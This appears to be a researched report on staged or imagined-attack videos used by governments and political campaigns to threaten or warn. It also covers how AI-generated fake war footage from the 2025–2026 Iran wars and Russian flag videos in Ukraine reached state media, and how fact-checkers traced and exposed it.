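Corrections came quickly but did not stop the video from spreading. By the morning of 2 July, a volunteer had written a note for Twitter's Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. The note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), identified the clip as an edited video that Ukraine's Defence Ministry had released in March 2022. The versions that Kulsum and AFP examined were still circulating after the note was written. Barco confirmed to Kulsum that the film was his. By then he had made his Instagram account private or taken the video down,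 but this did not remove the copies.

The film was unusually easy to misuse because its explanation came at the end, separate from the action. Anyone who cut the ending was left with shots that Barco had made to look like ordinary people's phone videos.

A small label in every frame would have been harder to remove than a closing title, but it would also have told viewers from the start that the explosions were fake, and Barco wanted to shock them. Save the Children did not face the same choice, because its film follows one actress through a year of her character's life in one-second clips, which would be hard to trim into something that looks like breaking news.

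## How are imagined attacks and disasters used to threaten, warn and campaign?

Barco and Lévy made the Paris film for a country under attack. Governments had been publishing similar scenes for years from the attacker's side, to show a rival what they could do to its cities and bases. Others have used imagined attacks to warn foreigners about an enemy or to frighten voters at home. Most presented the event as imagined, and the main exceptions involve natural disasters.

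### Threats

On 2 February 2013 Uriminzokkiri, a website run by the North Korean government, uploaded "On Board Unha-9" to YouTube. Seven weeks earlier, North Korea had put a satellite into orbit in a launch that Western governments regarded as a test of long-range missile technology. The video opens on a young man asleep, and the rest is apparently his dream, set to "We Are the World". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, described an imaginary North Korean space shuttle circling the Earth and a crowd that seems to be celebrating Korean reunification. About two minutes in, a city resembling New York burns behind a scorched US flag. The makers gloated in scrolling text that the "headquarters of evil" had lit the fire itself.

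The burning city in the North Korean video came from the video game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 3. Its maker, Activision, made a copyright complaint to YouTube, and the video was gone by the following Tuesday, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Copies survived on other sites. In another North Korean video, released that March, the White House appears in an electronic gunsight before the Capitol dome explodes, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *North Korean Propaganda Video "Threatens" Attack on U.S. Capital* (2013).

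North Korea was more explicit three years later. On 26 March 2016 another of its websites, DPRK Today, published "Last Chance", a four-minute film about the history of its relations with the United States, with pictures of the Korean War and of the US spy ship that North Korea captured in 1968. It ends with a computer-animated attack in which a submarine launches a missile that rises through the clouds, turns back to Earth and hits the road in front of the Lincoln Memorial in Washington. The Capitol explodes, and the US flag burns.

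The makers stated in Korean what would provoke such a strike, since viewers couldn't tell from the pictures. Translations differ. In the one that Rappler published, North Korea would use nuclear weapons if the "US imperialists budge an inch toward us". The Washington Times (2016) repeated a New York Times translation in which even a slight provocation would bring a "pre-emptive nuclear strike". The threat is conditional in both versions, which makes it an attempt at deterrence. It shows the other side what could happen if it doesn't hold back.

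Russia's president was less open about his target. On 1 March 2018, in his annual address to parliament, Vladimir Putin presented a new intercontinental missile, the Sarmat, while an animation played on two large screens behind him. Missiles circled the globe, avoided obstacles and descended on a coastline. DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, matched the coastline to Florida in *#PutinAtWar* (2018). The area on screen included Tampa, where the US military's Central Command has its headquarters.

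The researchers thought the graphics looked dated for a head of state's presentation. State-controlled Channel One had already shown them in a 2007 documentary about the Satan, the missile that the Sarmat was meant to replace. VOA's *The Kremlin, "Satan" and the State of Florida* compared the two versions. The 2007 film ended with explosions over Florida, while Putin's version stopped before the missiles reached the ground. The 2007 narrator also boasted that a single missile could destroy three American states, such as Maryland, Vermont and Rhode Island.

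The next day his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the animation showed "absolutely arbitrary geographical outlines" and that Russia was not going to attack anyone. The denial was implausible, but the Kremlin had reason to make it because international law restricts threats of force as well as the use of force. If the animation had shown an explosion over Florida, the denial would have been even less plausible. The Washington Free Beacon reported that Heather Nauert, the State Department's spokeswoman, called the animation "cheesy" and irresponsible.

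On 19 September 2020, China's air force posted a film called "The god of war H-6K goes on the attack!" on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The film lasts two minutes and 15 seconds and shows nuclear-capable H-6 bombers taking off from a desert base to music like a film trailer's. A pilot presses a button, and a missile destroys a base on an island. The film doesn't name the target, but Reuters reporters thought the runways matched those of Andersen Air Force Base on Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific.

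The air force's Propaganda and Culture Centre made the film, which drew 4.72 million views on Weibo, according to *Chinese propaganda video shows bombers attacking what looks like Guam* (Adamczyk, 2020). Viewers soon recognized parts of it. The missile's flight came from "Transformers: Revenge of the Fallen", where the island is supposed to be Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, and the explosion came from "The Rock", where it happens on Alcatraz. The film also used a scene from "The Hurt Locker". In "The Rock", an American jet has just dropped the bomb by accident. The Chinese editors started their excerpt after the jet had flown out of the frame, according to VOA's *Chinese Air Force Pilfers Hollywood Clips for Fake Attack Video*.

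Chinese state media had used Hollywood footage before, but as fabricated evidence. In 2011 they tried to pass off a scene from "Top Gun" in a news video as real film of a Chinese fighter destroying an enemy plane. In 2020, by contrast, the air force did not claim that its bombers had struck anything.

The timing helped viewers understand the message. Reuters reported in *China air force video appears to show simulated attack* that China was on its second day of drills near Taiwan, held in anger at a senior American official's visit to the island. The United States was also holding a large exercise near Guam. Collin Koh, an analyst quoted in RSIS's *‘ON THE ATTACK’ China ‘Bombs American Base on Guam’* (2020), read the film as a warning that even bases far from Taiwan might be attacked if war broke out.

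Reuters' *China’s Hollywood-style Guam attack video dismissed as propaganda* reported that Andersen's commander, Brigadier General Jeremy Sloane, called the Chinese air force's video of a simulated attack on Guam propaganda intended to "coerce and antagonise". American commanders still took the weapons seriously. Stars and Stripes' *Chinese air force video shows simulated bomber attack on Pacific island* put the bomber's combat radius at nearly 2,200 miles, enough to reach Guam, and reported that the head of US forces in the region wanted a new missile-defence system on the island.

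Russian state television went much further than Putin had. On 1 May 2022, nearly ten weeks into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the presenter Dmitry Kiselyov told viewers of the channel Russia-1 that one Sarmat missile could sink the British Isles. A graphic showed a missile wiping Britain off the map. He then said that Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, could raise a giant wave and leave behind a "radioactive desert". The Irish Post's *Russian state TV shows simulation of nuclear attack on Ireland* (2022) noted that the explosion on screen was off Donegal and destroyed Ireland too.

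Kiselyov told Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, "Just one launch, Boris, and England is gone." Fortune (2022) linked the broadcast to Johnson's visit to Kyiv the month before and to his foreign secretary's call for a Ukrainian victory.

Staff at the channel had apparently made the computer-generated graphics in a hurry. In *Russian TV Segment On Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo Destroying Britain Is Misleading*, the naval analyst Sutton pointed out that the torpedo leaves from the submarine's side when it should leave from the bow. He suspected that the channel had copied the mistake from his early drawings. Kiselyov's staff also gave the warhead a yield of 100 megatons, whereas newer estimates are around two. Sutton advised taking Poseidon very seriously but disregarding the video.

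Kiselyov, who ran a state news agency, had once talked on air of turning the United States into "radioactive ash". VICE's *‘A Circus Show’* treated the Britain broadcast as one of many nuclear threats on Russian state television. Such broadcasts are useful to the Kremlin because a presenter can make threats that would cause a diplomatic crisis if the president made them.

Russian state media were still spreading such scenes in 2026, though the best-documented one came from Iran. On 24 March, less than a month into the war with the United States and Israel, Iran's state broadcaster IRIB and a Telegram channel affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards shared a minute-long AI-generated video. It shows the dispossession of Native Americans, the atomic bombing of Japan and the Vietnam War, then ends with a missile striking the Statue of Liberty, so that the strike looks like punishment. The slogan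 is "One vengeance for all". Vilches Arguello (2026) reported in *Iran Posts AI Video Showing Missile Striking Statue of Liberty* that the Russian state outlet RT then posted the video on X.

Nobody could have mistaken the clip for news film. Its statue has the head of Baal, a false god in the Bible, and holds the Talmud, so the makers were also blaming Jews for American policy. A milder Chinese clip about the same war, from the state television network CCTV, illustrated the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz with Persian cats practising martial arts and an eagle-headed figure representing the United States. Five months later, President Trump used the same method against Iran, posting his own AI videos of Kharg Island exploding.

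### Israel's warnings to Europe

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and immediately began to argue that it was protecting other countries too. Its military published a video with the caption "If we don't stop them, you're next", which is close to the last line of the Paris film. The narrator first asks viewers to suppose that their worst enemy planned to annihilate them, then says that Israel "doesn't need to imagine". *'If We Don't Stop Them, You're Next'* (Pandey, 2025) lists 19 countries named in the video as Iran's next targets. They include Britain, France and Germany and, oddly, China and Russia, which are on good terms with Iran.

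The government also paid to present its case to Europeans on YouTube. In an advertisement that drew 1.5 million views in three weeks, the narrator said Iran was developing missiles with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, which would put Europe within reach. The narrator then said, "This isn't tomorrow's threat. It is today's reality," although the advertisement had described the missiles as still in development.

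These advertisements do not seem to have shown a European city being hit. The most detailed account is MacLeod (2025), *Google Helped Israel Spread War Propaganda to 45 Million Europeans*, in MintPress News, an American site fiercely hostile to Israel. MacLeod describes ominous music and a map on which almost all of Europe turns blood red, and takes the colour to mean a nuclear attack. A critic this hostile would surely have mentioned a strike on a city if the advertisements had shown one. Voice7 News, a weaker source, lists "animated simulations", interviews with experts and film of Iranian military parades, but doesn't describe a strike on any particular place.

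On 13 June a Facebook user posted a video of what looked like missile-shaped balloons floating past Radio City Hall in New York, with the slogan "Iran is your problem too!" The video shows no explosions. Lead Stories found that an advertising agency, Cracker TLV, had created the scene digitally and had made earlier videos of other objects moving down the same street.

MacLeod's headline figure of 45 million is a month's views of everything that Israel's foreign ministry had uploaded, including videos about aid to Gaza. Nearly all the views seem to have been paid for, because the videos had very few likes or comments. The figure therefore reflects how much Israel was willing to spend and is weak evidence of how many people were persuaded. DW reported that, according to a government document, Israel had spent at least €42 million on advertising campaigns on all subjects since mid-June 2025.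 Indicator's *How Israel uses Google ads in its information offensive against Iran* found that some of the Iran advertisements made debatable claims and that Google had mislabelled some of them.

Israel repeated the warning in March 2026, this time citing a real launch. New Kerala's *Iran has ability to attack countries in Europe, Asia, Africa* (2026) reports that on 21 March the Israeli military said Iran had fired a missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach London, Paris and Berlin. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke the next day at the site of a missile strike in the Israeli town of Arad. The Algemeiner's *Netanyahu in Arad* (2026) quotes him as saying that the previous 48 hours had proved that Iran "endangers the entire world". A United Nations transcript records a speaker making the same case to the Security Council, using a map that showed the missiles reaching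 Paris, London, Copenhagen and Riga. The speaker added that if the range had doubled once, it could double again and reach the United States.

An analyst named Garofalo disagreed in *Is Europe ready for a battle with Tehran?*, published by the Israeli news site Ynet. He granted that a 4,000-kilometre missile could theoretically reach parts of Europe, if Iran had one that was truly operational. But Iran would also need reliable missiles that could get past air defences and hit their targets, launchers that survived long enough to fire, and leaders willing to accept NATO's response. He saw no evidence that Iran could reliably strike European targets. The warnings may rely on range because it is the easiest of these factors to show on a map.

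### A British television series

The British broadcaster Sky showed *The Wargame* over four nights from 21 September 2026. In the series, former politicians and officials play a British cabinet facing a Russian attack about six months in the future. Michael Gove, a former Conservative minister, plays the prime minister, and Nicola Sturgeon, once Scotland's first minister, plays the deputy. TechRadar's headline was *The Wargame uses AI-generated footage to simulate Russian missile attacks*, with the added line "this is not real, but it could be".

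The participants improvised the British decisions, while the producers instructed the people playing Russia and other countries. According to *The Wargame*, Sky's own guide, the cabinet received invented news reports, intelligence and social media footage and had to respond as though events were happening in real time. The crisis starts with the murder of two Royal Air Force pilots and escalates to missiles hitting Britain. The cabinet then decides to strike a Russian base in Kaliningrad, a piece of Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

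Sky (2026) announced all this as a "constructed documentary" and a simulation, so the AI footage is a mock-up. Critics objected to the series's purpose. Taylor (2026), in *Sky’s The Wargame might be prescient*, called it an early attempt to prepare the British public for war. She pointed to a March policy paper from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, that urged governments to work with screenwriters and film producers to explain defence spending. Participants in the series repeatedly say that Britain is badly under-equipped. Taylor's argument rests on the resemblance between the paper's advice and the programme, and she does not show that the government was involved.

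Overton (2026), in *Sky has been told about defence industry links in The Wargame*, complained that Sky's biographies of several politicians and military figures in the series left out their current links to the defence industry. Viewers knew the missiles were fictional, but Sky had not told them that some of the people calling for more weapons had ties to companies that sell them.

The Russian embassy in London also responded. Days after the last episode, it warned on Telegram that Russia would answer any British or NATO military action against its territory with all means, "including nuclear weapons". It named the series as a place where people had explored a strike on Kaliningrad. The embassy called the strike "hypothetical" and evidently knew the series was fiction, though LADbible's *Russia threatens nuclear retaliation if UK carries out strike* (2026) joked that someone should explain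 to the Russians that television isn't real. The statement was aimed at people who might want to carry out such a strike, and the series gave the embassy an occasion to make it.

### Campaigns and disasters at home

American campaigners have also used imagined attacks to warn voters what could happen if an opponent wins. On 25 April 2023, the day President Joe Biden announced that he would seek re-election, the Republican National Committee released a half-minute advertisement called "Beat Biden". It begins with Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris celebrating victory in 2024. Invented newsreaders then report that China has invaded Taiwan, that 500 regional banks have closed and that officials have shut down San Francisco because of crime and drugs. The pictures show explosions among tower blocks, boarded-up shops and soldiers patrolling American streets.

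The committee had made the pictures with AI. Small text in the corner of the screen read "Built entirely with AI imagery", and the YouTube caption described a possible future under a re-elected Biden. News organisations covered the advertisement largely because a major party had used AI to make it. Democrats in Congress soon cited the advertisement to argue for compulsory labels on political advertisements containing AI imagery, although this one already had a label.

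In October 2024, some Republicans shared an unlabelled synthetic still image of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat on floodwater. Hurricane Helene had killed more than 200 people in the south-eastern United States, and Republicans were accusing the Biden administration of failing the survivors. Two versions of the image circulated, and in one the girl had an extra finger.

Senator Mike Lee of Utah posted the image and later deleted it. Amy Kremer, who represented Georgia on the Republican National Committee, left her post up after other users told her that the picture was AI-generated. She wrote that she didn't know where it came from and that "it doesn't matter", because it represented what people were going through. The flood and the suffering were real, as was the Iranian attack on the base in Qatar that a fake clip depicted. But the picture had moved people because they believed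 the girl was a real survivor who should have been rescued.

By the time Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, anyone could make video of this kind. OpenAI had released the second version of Sora four weeks earlier, and social media filled with clips of flooded streets, wrecked buildings and sharks swimming in a hotel pool. Many still carried Sora's watermark. Most people posting them seem to have wanted views, and no party was campaigning on the storm. Dana Morris Dixon, the minister responsible for information, told Jamaicans that many of the videos they were seeing were fake and asked them to rely on official channels. Fake flood footage is harmful during a hurricane even when it has no political purpose, because people use video to decide which roads are passable and where to shelter.

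### What each sender gains

A government gains little from making a threat look realistic, because the threat depends on what the government can do. Poor pictures can do some damage, as the Chinese air force found when discussion of its footage turned to Michael Bay's films. The sender can safely admit that the scene is invented, but it may prefer to leave the target vague so that it can frighten the Americans while telling everyone else that the coastline was arbitrary. Extreme realism is also risky for the sender, because the other side might mistake an imagined strike for a real one and respond before anyone had explained.

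A warning has to be both vivid and trusted, and these aims can conflict. Ukraine's parliament chose a vivid film and gave its opponents an example of official fakery. Israel's map was less gripping, but its claim about range, though exaggerated, was one that Garofalo and others could test. A viewer who knows that Paris isn't burning may be less wary of a red map, because it looks like information. Sky could be both vivid and candid because its audience had chosen to watch a drama over four evenings and didn't need to believe that any of it had happened. People who saw a ten-second excerpt on a phone would not have that context.

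The label did little harm to the Republican committee's advertisement, because the advertisement played on fears that its intended audience already had. It also protected the party from an accusation of forgery and brought in free coverage. By contrast, few people would have shared the image of the girl in the boat as a reproach to the government if it had been labelled "AI-generated". When Kremer learned that it was, she defended the picture as a symbol, in effect calling it a mock-up after the fact.

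## How did fake scenes of ruined cities reach Iranian state media?

During the wars of 2025 and 2026, Iranian state media published fake pictures of wrecked cities, downed jets and burning towers as news. Unlike the Statue of Liberty video, these were fabricated evidence. *Iran's state media ramps up disinformation campaign as the US-Iran conflict wages* (Lahiri, 2026) reported that NewsGuard, a US company that rates news outlets, had found Iranian outlets increasingly using AI-doctored images, often made by people outside the country.

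### "Doomsday in Tel Aviv"

On 28 May 2025, sixteen days before Israel attacked Iran, someone posted a video on TikTok and Instagram that joined two clips of what looked like drone footage of a dense city, with many buildings reduced to rubble. The Instagram account's description mentioned artificial intelligence, and Full Fact found many similar ruins there, along with plainly unreal videos, so anyone who opened the account could have guessed that the footage was AI-generated.

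After the war began, social media users shared the video with the caption "doomsday in Tel Aviv!" The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper tied to the Iranian state, posted it on X with the word "Breaking". *The First AI War*, by the Canada-based Iranian fact-checking organisation Factnameh, traced the video to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly made fantasy videos of destruction. X users attached a Community Note to the newspaper's post, but the post stayed up.

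Full Fact pointed out that two cars in the video merge into one at a junction. Many copies in circulation were too grainy for viewers to notice this.

Other clips took a similar path. Atkinson (2025), in *Social media bombarded by fake AI videos of Israel-Iran conflict*, traced a fake of a damaged Ben Gurion airport to @3amelyon, an Instagram account that described itself as "resisting artificial intelligence" and had posted the clip on 27 May. Users had also passed off the account's clips of destroyed skyscrapers as real. The account may belong to the maker of the "doomsday" video, but Full Fact doesn't name the account it found. Factly (2025), an Indian fact-checking site, traced several other viral clips to TikTok creators who regularly posted AI-made war footage.

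Fars News, which is close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, then published a compilation called "Tel Aviv Before and After the War with Iran". So did Nour News and Shargh, a privately owned reformist newspaper. Factnameh judged that nearly all the footage was AI-generated. Shargh's use of it shows that the fakes appealed to editors outside state newsrooms.

Press TV, the state's English-language channel, published a fake video of a missile hitting Tel Aviv and quickly deleted it. Factnameh called the explosion cartoonish. Chopra and colleagues reported that the Tehran Times posted another missile video that still had the watermark of Google's video generator, Veo, at the bottom. An editor who watched it carefully would have seen the watermark, so either nobody checked the video or nobody minded that it was fake.

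The same outlets were careless with real footage too. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, found that state television had illustrated the first day of the war with footage of Russian missile launches from 2022. A week later the channel showed silent footage of an Israeli attack on Tehran while discussing Iranian strikes on Israel. Press TV captioned a photograph of explosions in Ukraine "Tel Aviv, now". The outlets evidently wanted pictures of Iranian success and used whatever they could find, including AI clips.

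### The F-35s that nobody shot down

Iranian media also claimed that Iran had shot down two Israeli F-35s, American-made stealth fighters, and captured a female pilot. Sadeghi, Howard and Lin (2025) found in *Iranian State-Affiliated False Claims Tracker* that the photograph of the supposed pilot showed a Chilean navy lieutenant in 2021.

The pictures of wrecked jets had visible errors. State television aired one with a misplaced Star of David on the jet and untouched grass around the crash site. Another showed a jet half-buried in sand, with people beside it as large as the vehicles. A TikTok video with 21.1 million views, supposedly of an F-35 being hit, came from a flight simulator, according to BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*. Lisa Kaplan, who runs the analysis company Alethea, told BBC Verify that if all the clips were real, Iran would have destroyed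 15 per cent of Israel's F-35s, but BBC Verify had not authenticated any of the clips.

Kaplan also said that accounts Alethea had previously linked to Russian influence operations were driving some of the attention to the F-35. She argued that Russia has no effective way to counter the aircraft and benefits if other countries lose confidence in it.

Iranian officials and media repeated the claim for weeks. On 10 July, more than two weeks after the ceasefire, state television withdrew it as false and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". The channel did not tell viewers that it had helped to spread the claim.

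*Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) describes a near-total internet blackout, imposed by Iran's own government, that covered much of the country by 18 June. Until some connections returned on 21 June, most people depended on official news and had few other ways to find out what was happening. Official news played down the Israeli bombing and presented it as ineffective. Alimardani and Gregory work for Witness, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence.

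### A burning tower, a radar and a skyline

Within days of the first strikes on Iran in 2026, its state media had published a new set of fakes.

The best-known fake video shows a crowd looking up at fire and smoke pouring from a high-rise. Kansara and Negahdari reported for the BBC, in *What Iranians are being told about the war*, that Press TV posted it on Facebook with the words "Smoke rises from a high-rise in Bahrain following Iran's attack" and later deleted it. Two cars in the clip are fused together, and a man's elbow passes through a backpack. Iran had hit buildings in Bahrain, but Varma noted in *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shared as One of Iranian Strike in Bahrain* that the real footage of the strike was filmed at night, while the fake is set in daylight.

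The evidence about who shared the clip varies in strength. The BBC documented that Press TV posted it. *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation about the Iran* (2026), an Associated Press report carried in The Journal, attributed the sharing to accounts associated with the Iranian government. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Iran's AI disinformation campaign* says that officials circulated the clip on 2 March, but the only account it names as doing so is one it ties to the Tehran Times. Nobody has established who made the video. Sharon (2026) had exposed it by the evening of 2 March in *Iran strikes high-rise building in Bahrain, fire erupts?*

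The Tehran Times posted two satellite pictures on X and wrote that an Iranian drone had "completely destroyed" an American radar in Qatar that day. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) reports that the post had more than 950,000 views. The pictures actually show a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matches a Google Earth image from February 2025. In the "after" picture, buildings have changed shape, but the parked vehicles are in the same places as a year earlier. BBC Verify ran this picture through Google's detector for its own invisible watermark and found that someone had generated or edited it with a Google AI tool.

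Iran had in fact attacked the base in Bahrain, and commercial satellite pictures later showed the damage. *A War of Narratives Powered by AI*, by ASL19, the group that runs Factnameh, reported that a radar site in northern Qatar had also been hit. The newspaper had therefore illustrated an exaggerated claim about one damaged site with a fake picture of the other. Genuine pictures take time to appear, and they became scarcer during the war. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reported that Planet Labs, a large satellite company, had extended its delay on high-resolution pictures of the region from four days to two weeks.

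In *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, Malashenko (2026) traced a clip of missiles falling on the Tel Aviv skyline to linked Facebook and Instagram accounts, where its maker had posted it on 2 March. The caption read like a prompt for a video generator, including details such as faint sirens and a shaking camera, and ended by saying that the video was made with AI "for entertainment purposes only". The next day an X user posted the clip with an Arabic caption saying that Israel was burning. Iranian missiles had struck central Israel that same day, which made the claim plausible.

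Malashenko's *FAKE Video Purported To Show Real-Life 'Moment Iran Destroyed U.S. Navy Fleet* (2026) found that an account that disclosed its use of AI was also the source of a clip of a burning American fleet in Bahrain. AAP FactCheck's *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* traced a video of air strikes on high-rises to an Instagram post with the same "entertainment" disclaimer. Malashenko doesn't report that any state outlet shared the skyline clip, but Telegram channels linked to the Revolutionary Guards circulated a similar one, titled "Apocalyptic footage of Iran's missile barrage". It appeared to show an attack seen from a window beside an Israeli flag, and the rooftops in it repeat the same pattern.

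The clearest example of a fake from an official account came from Iran's embassy in Austria. After a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 160 people, most of them children, the embassy posted a picture of a child's blood-spattered schoolbag. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reported that a Spanish fact-checking team had found the picture came from a Google AI tool. Mahsa Alimardani, the co-author of the 2025 article, told PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2026) that the Iranian government had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery" and so helped people who denied the bombing. Some of the government's opponents claimed that a genuine aerial photograph of the children's funeral was AI-generated, but the BBC matched it to a cemetery 3.7 kilometres from the school.

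### Counting the fakes

The three most popular fake videos BBC Verify found about the June 2025 war had more than 100 million views combined across several platforms. By 26 June, NewsGuard's tracker listed 26 false claims and 78 websites that had spread them, but the claims included rumours and mislabelled photographs as well as AI images.

*Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson, 2026) reported that The New York Times had identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks of the war. The newspaper counted each fake once, however many people posted it. The count includes only fakes its reporters found, and they could not see inside the private messaging apps where many fakes also circulated.

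The newspaper said people had seen these fakes millions of times. BBC Verify estimated that the fakes it examined had hundreds of millions of views. The higher estimate is easier to believe because BBC Verify found that a single video, of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, had tens of millions of views. Another, of missiles striking Tel Aviv, appeared in more than 300 posts. As with the Paris film, these totals are numbers of plays, not of people.

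Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026) gives a more precise figure of 145 million views for what it calls a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign, 72 per cent of them on TikTok. Cyabra is an Israeli company that sells software for detecting fake accounts, so it has a commercial interest in finding large campaigns. The report's dates are also confusing. According to the summary, the campaign reached that total in under two weeks, but the company's two investigations ran from 28 February to 23 March, and it describes 40 million views in the later period as additional. It classed 19 per cent of the accounts in its first investigation as inauthentic and credited them with about 18 million potential views, a small part of the 145 million.

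NewsGuard's longer-running count, *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026), had listed 151 false claims about the war by 28 August, the great majority favourable to Iran. Only a handful had started with Iranian state media. NewsGuard suggests this might be due to the bombing of Iran's leadership and of its state broadcaster's headquarters, and adds that Iran has always produced much less disinformation than Russia or China.

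### From a hobbyist to an official

Put together, the cases suggest a chain with four links.

1. A creator makes a clip of destruction for fun, for followers or for money, and often says that it is AI.
2. Accounts that collect war footage repost the clip as news, without the creator's label.
3. A state outlet publishes it.
4. Officials repeat the claim or publish fakes of their own.

Money partly explains the first two steps. X shares revenue with users whose posts draw large audiences. To join the scheme, users need a paid subscription and five million views in three months. Timothy Graham, the Queensland researcher, estimated for BBC Verify that X pays about $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, a fake with ten million verified views would earn roughly $100, so the scheme rewards people who post constantly, which AI makes easy. Victoire Rio of the non-profit What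 To Fix told BBC Verify that people can now automate nearly all the work of getting such clips onto social media.

In March 2026, as X tightened its payment rules, its head of product said that 99 per cent of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to profit from its payment scheme. That is X's own estimate, and the company doesn't publish how many accounts it pays. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank that is hawkish on Iran, told PolitiFact that he had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, and that some appeared to be earning money.

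One account that collects war footage, Daily Iran Military, grew from just over 700,000 followers on X to 1.4 million between 13 and 19 June 2025. BBC Verify found no obvious ties between the account and the Iranian authorities and could not establish who ran it. Like similar accounts, it had a blue tick and an official-sounding name, and some people believed such accounts were government channels.

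Iranian outlets could not send camera crews to film damage in Tel Aviv, so ready-made footage had an obvious appeal.

None of these clips has been traced all the way from its maker to state media. For the "doomsday" video, investigators know the creator's account and the state newspaper that published it, but not whether the newspaper found it on TikTok or through somebody else. The maker of the Bahrain tower clip is unknown. The skyline clip has a known maker, but no state outlet is documented as having published it.

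Pictures can also pass from the state to independent newsrooms. Der Spiegel and other German media used pictures from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, that they had received through a French photo agency. Der Spiegel removed several because they were very likely AI-generated. According to The Decoder, an Iranian photographer admitted supplying pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without disclosing their source.

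### Who was directing it?

Iran's government controls its state outlets, so it is responsible for what they broadcast. It also runs covert networks. In March 2026, Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub identified about 60 accounts linked to the Revolutionary Guards, some posing as Latina women from Texas or California. The accounts had been posting about subjects such as immigration and Scottish independence, but switched to supporting Iran's government after the strikes of 28 February. Also in March, Meta said it had removed 294 Instagram accounts belonging to an Iranian operation but had not yet seen new campaigns connected with the war, which usually take time to set up.

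It is much less certain that the government organised the flood of AI clips. Cyabra infers a central operation from the content and timing of the posts. Unrelated accounts published the same videos with nearly the same captions and hashtags. They published 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC on 5 March and another 1,191 at 11:00. One account uploaded seven videos in a minute.

People running many accounts for money would probably also schedule posts and copy captions. Cyabra found generator instructions left in some captions, which proves that the clips were synthetic, but the openly labelled "entertainment" videos had them too. The company cites no order or payment from Tehran. On 1 March the US military released film of strikes on Iranian warplanes, and within hours inauthentic accounts were claiming that the planes were painted decoys. This is Cyabra's strongest evidence of a political purpose, because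 people seeking views would have less reason to make that claim.

Alimardani distinguishes between real events that the government spins, AI disinformation that the state makes, and accounts that use AI to spread the government's story. She told PolitiFact that the people behind those accounts might be sincere sympathizers or contractors, and that it was hard to know which. Emerson Brooking, who directs strategy at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, said that Iran's covert propaganda is biased and secretly placed but "rarely wholly invented". By his account, the government usually hides who is speaking rather than inventing explosions.

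### Fakes that favoured Israel

In June 2025, supporters of Israel also shared synthetic footage, mainly to show Iranians turning against their rulers. In one widely shared video, a crowd in Tehran chants "We love Israel". AAP FactCheck's *Iranian pro-Israel chant video is AI-generated* describes a woman in it whose face dissolves and a person who becomes a floating head. A TikTok video with more than 660,000 views supposedly showed Iranian sites that Israel had destroyed, but DW found that firefighters in it vanish.

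AI videos that circulated in March 2026 appeared to show a member of the Revolutionary Guards bundling his family into a car, and masked men fleeing to Afghanistan with passports full of unreadable letters. Another showed bombs falling on a Tehran street, with missiles that travelled upwards after impact.

Israeli officials also posted old or AI-generated material. In June 2025 the military posted old film of missile barrages, which received a Community Note, and the foreign minister posted a clip, probably AI-made, of a real Israeli strike on Tehran's Evin prison. In 2026 Netanyahu's account published a 72-second address in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak, using real video and an AI-generated voice.

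BBC Verify found that most of the pro-Israeli disinformation it saw in June 2025 was old footage of protests, and most of the items on NewsGuard's 2026 list favour Iran. Iran's side had more use for fake scenes of destruction because its missiles did limited damage, while Israel could show without AI that it was able to hit Tehran.

### Russian flags at Kostyantynivka

Three months after the fakes of the Bahrain tower, similar methods appeared in the war in Ukraine. Russian forces were fighting to take Kostyantynivka, a fortified city in the Donetsk region. On 15 June 2026, videos appeared of soldiers holding Russian flags on the city's western outskirts, in its south-west and in the nearby settlement of Dovha Balka. Russia's Defence Ministry announced that day that its forces had captured the settlement.

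The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank that maps the front, wrote in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 15, 2026* (2026) that the videos might be AI-generated. The Ukrainian general commanding the sector estimated that 93 to 153 Russian soldiers had slipped into Kostyantynivka. He said Russian commanders had already reported the city's capture to their superiors and were attacking to make the reports true.

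Outside analysts work out where a video was filmed to judge who holds the ground, and the method exploits this. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers had been sneaking into places they didn't control to film themselves with a flag. AI makes the dangerous trip unnecessary. According to ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), the makers take real footage of a settlement and insert a soldier and a flag. As with clips generated from a photograph, checking the location doesn't expose the fake. The mistakes are in what was added, such as soldiers of impossible size or a flag that melts into a roof, and quick cuts and sudden zooms keep those parts on screen only briefly.

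ISW counted at least 35 suspected videos of this kind between 1 June and 30 August. Detection software rated at least ten of them, with high confidence, as altered, so most of the count depends on ISW analysts' judgement. Four of the suspected videos showed Kostyantynivka on 3 and 4 July, as Vladimir Putin was making exaggerated claims about the city at a televised-style meeting with commanders. An aide said Putin then stressed its capture in a call with Donald Trump. There is no evidence of what Trump thought of the claim, or that he had seen the videos.

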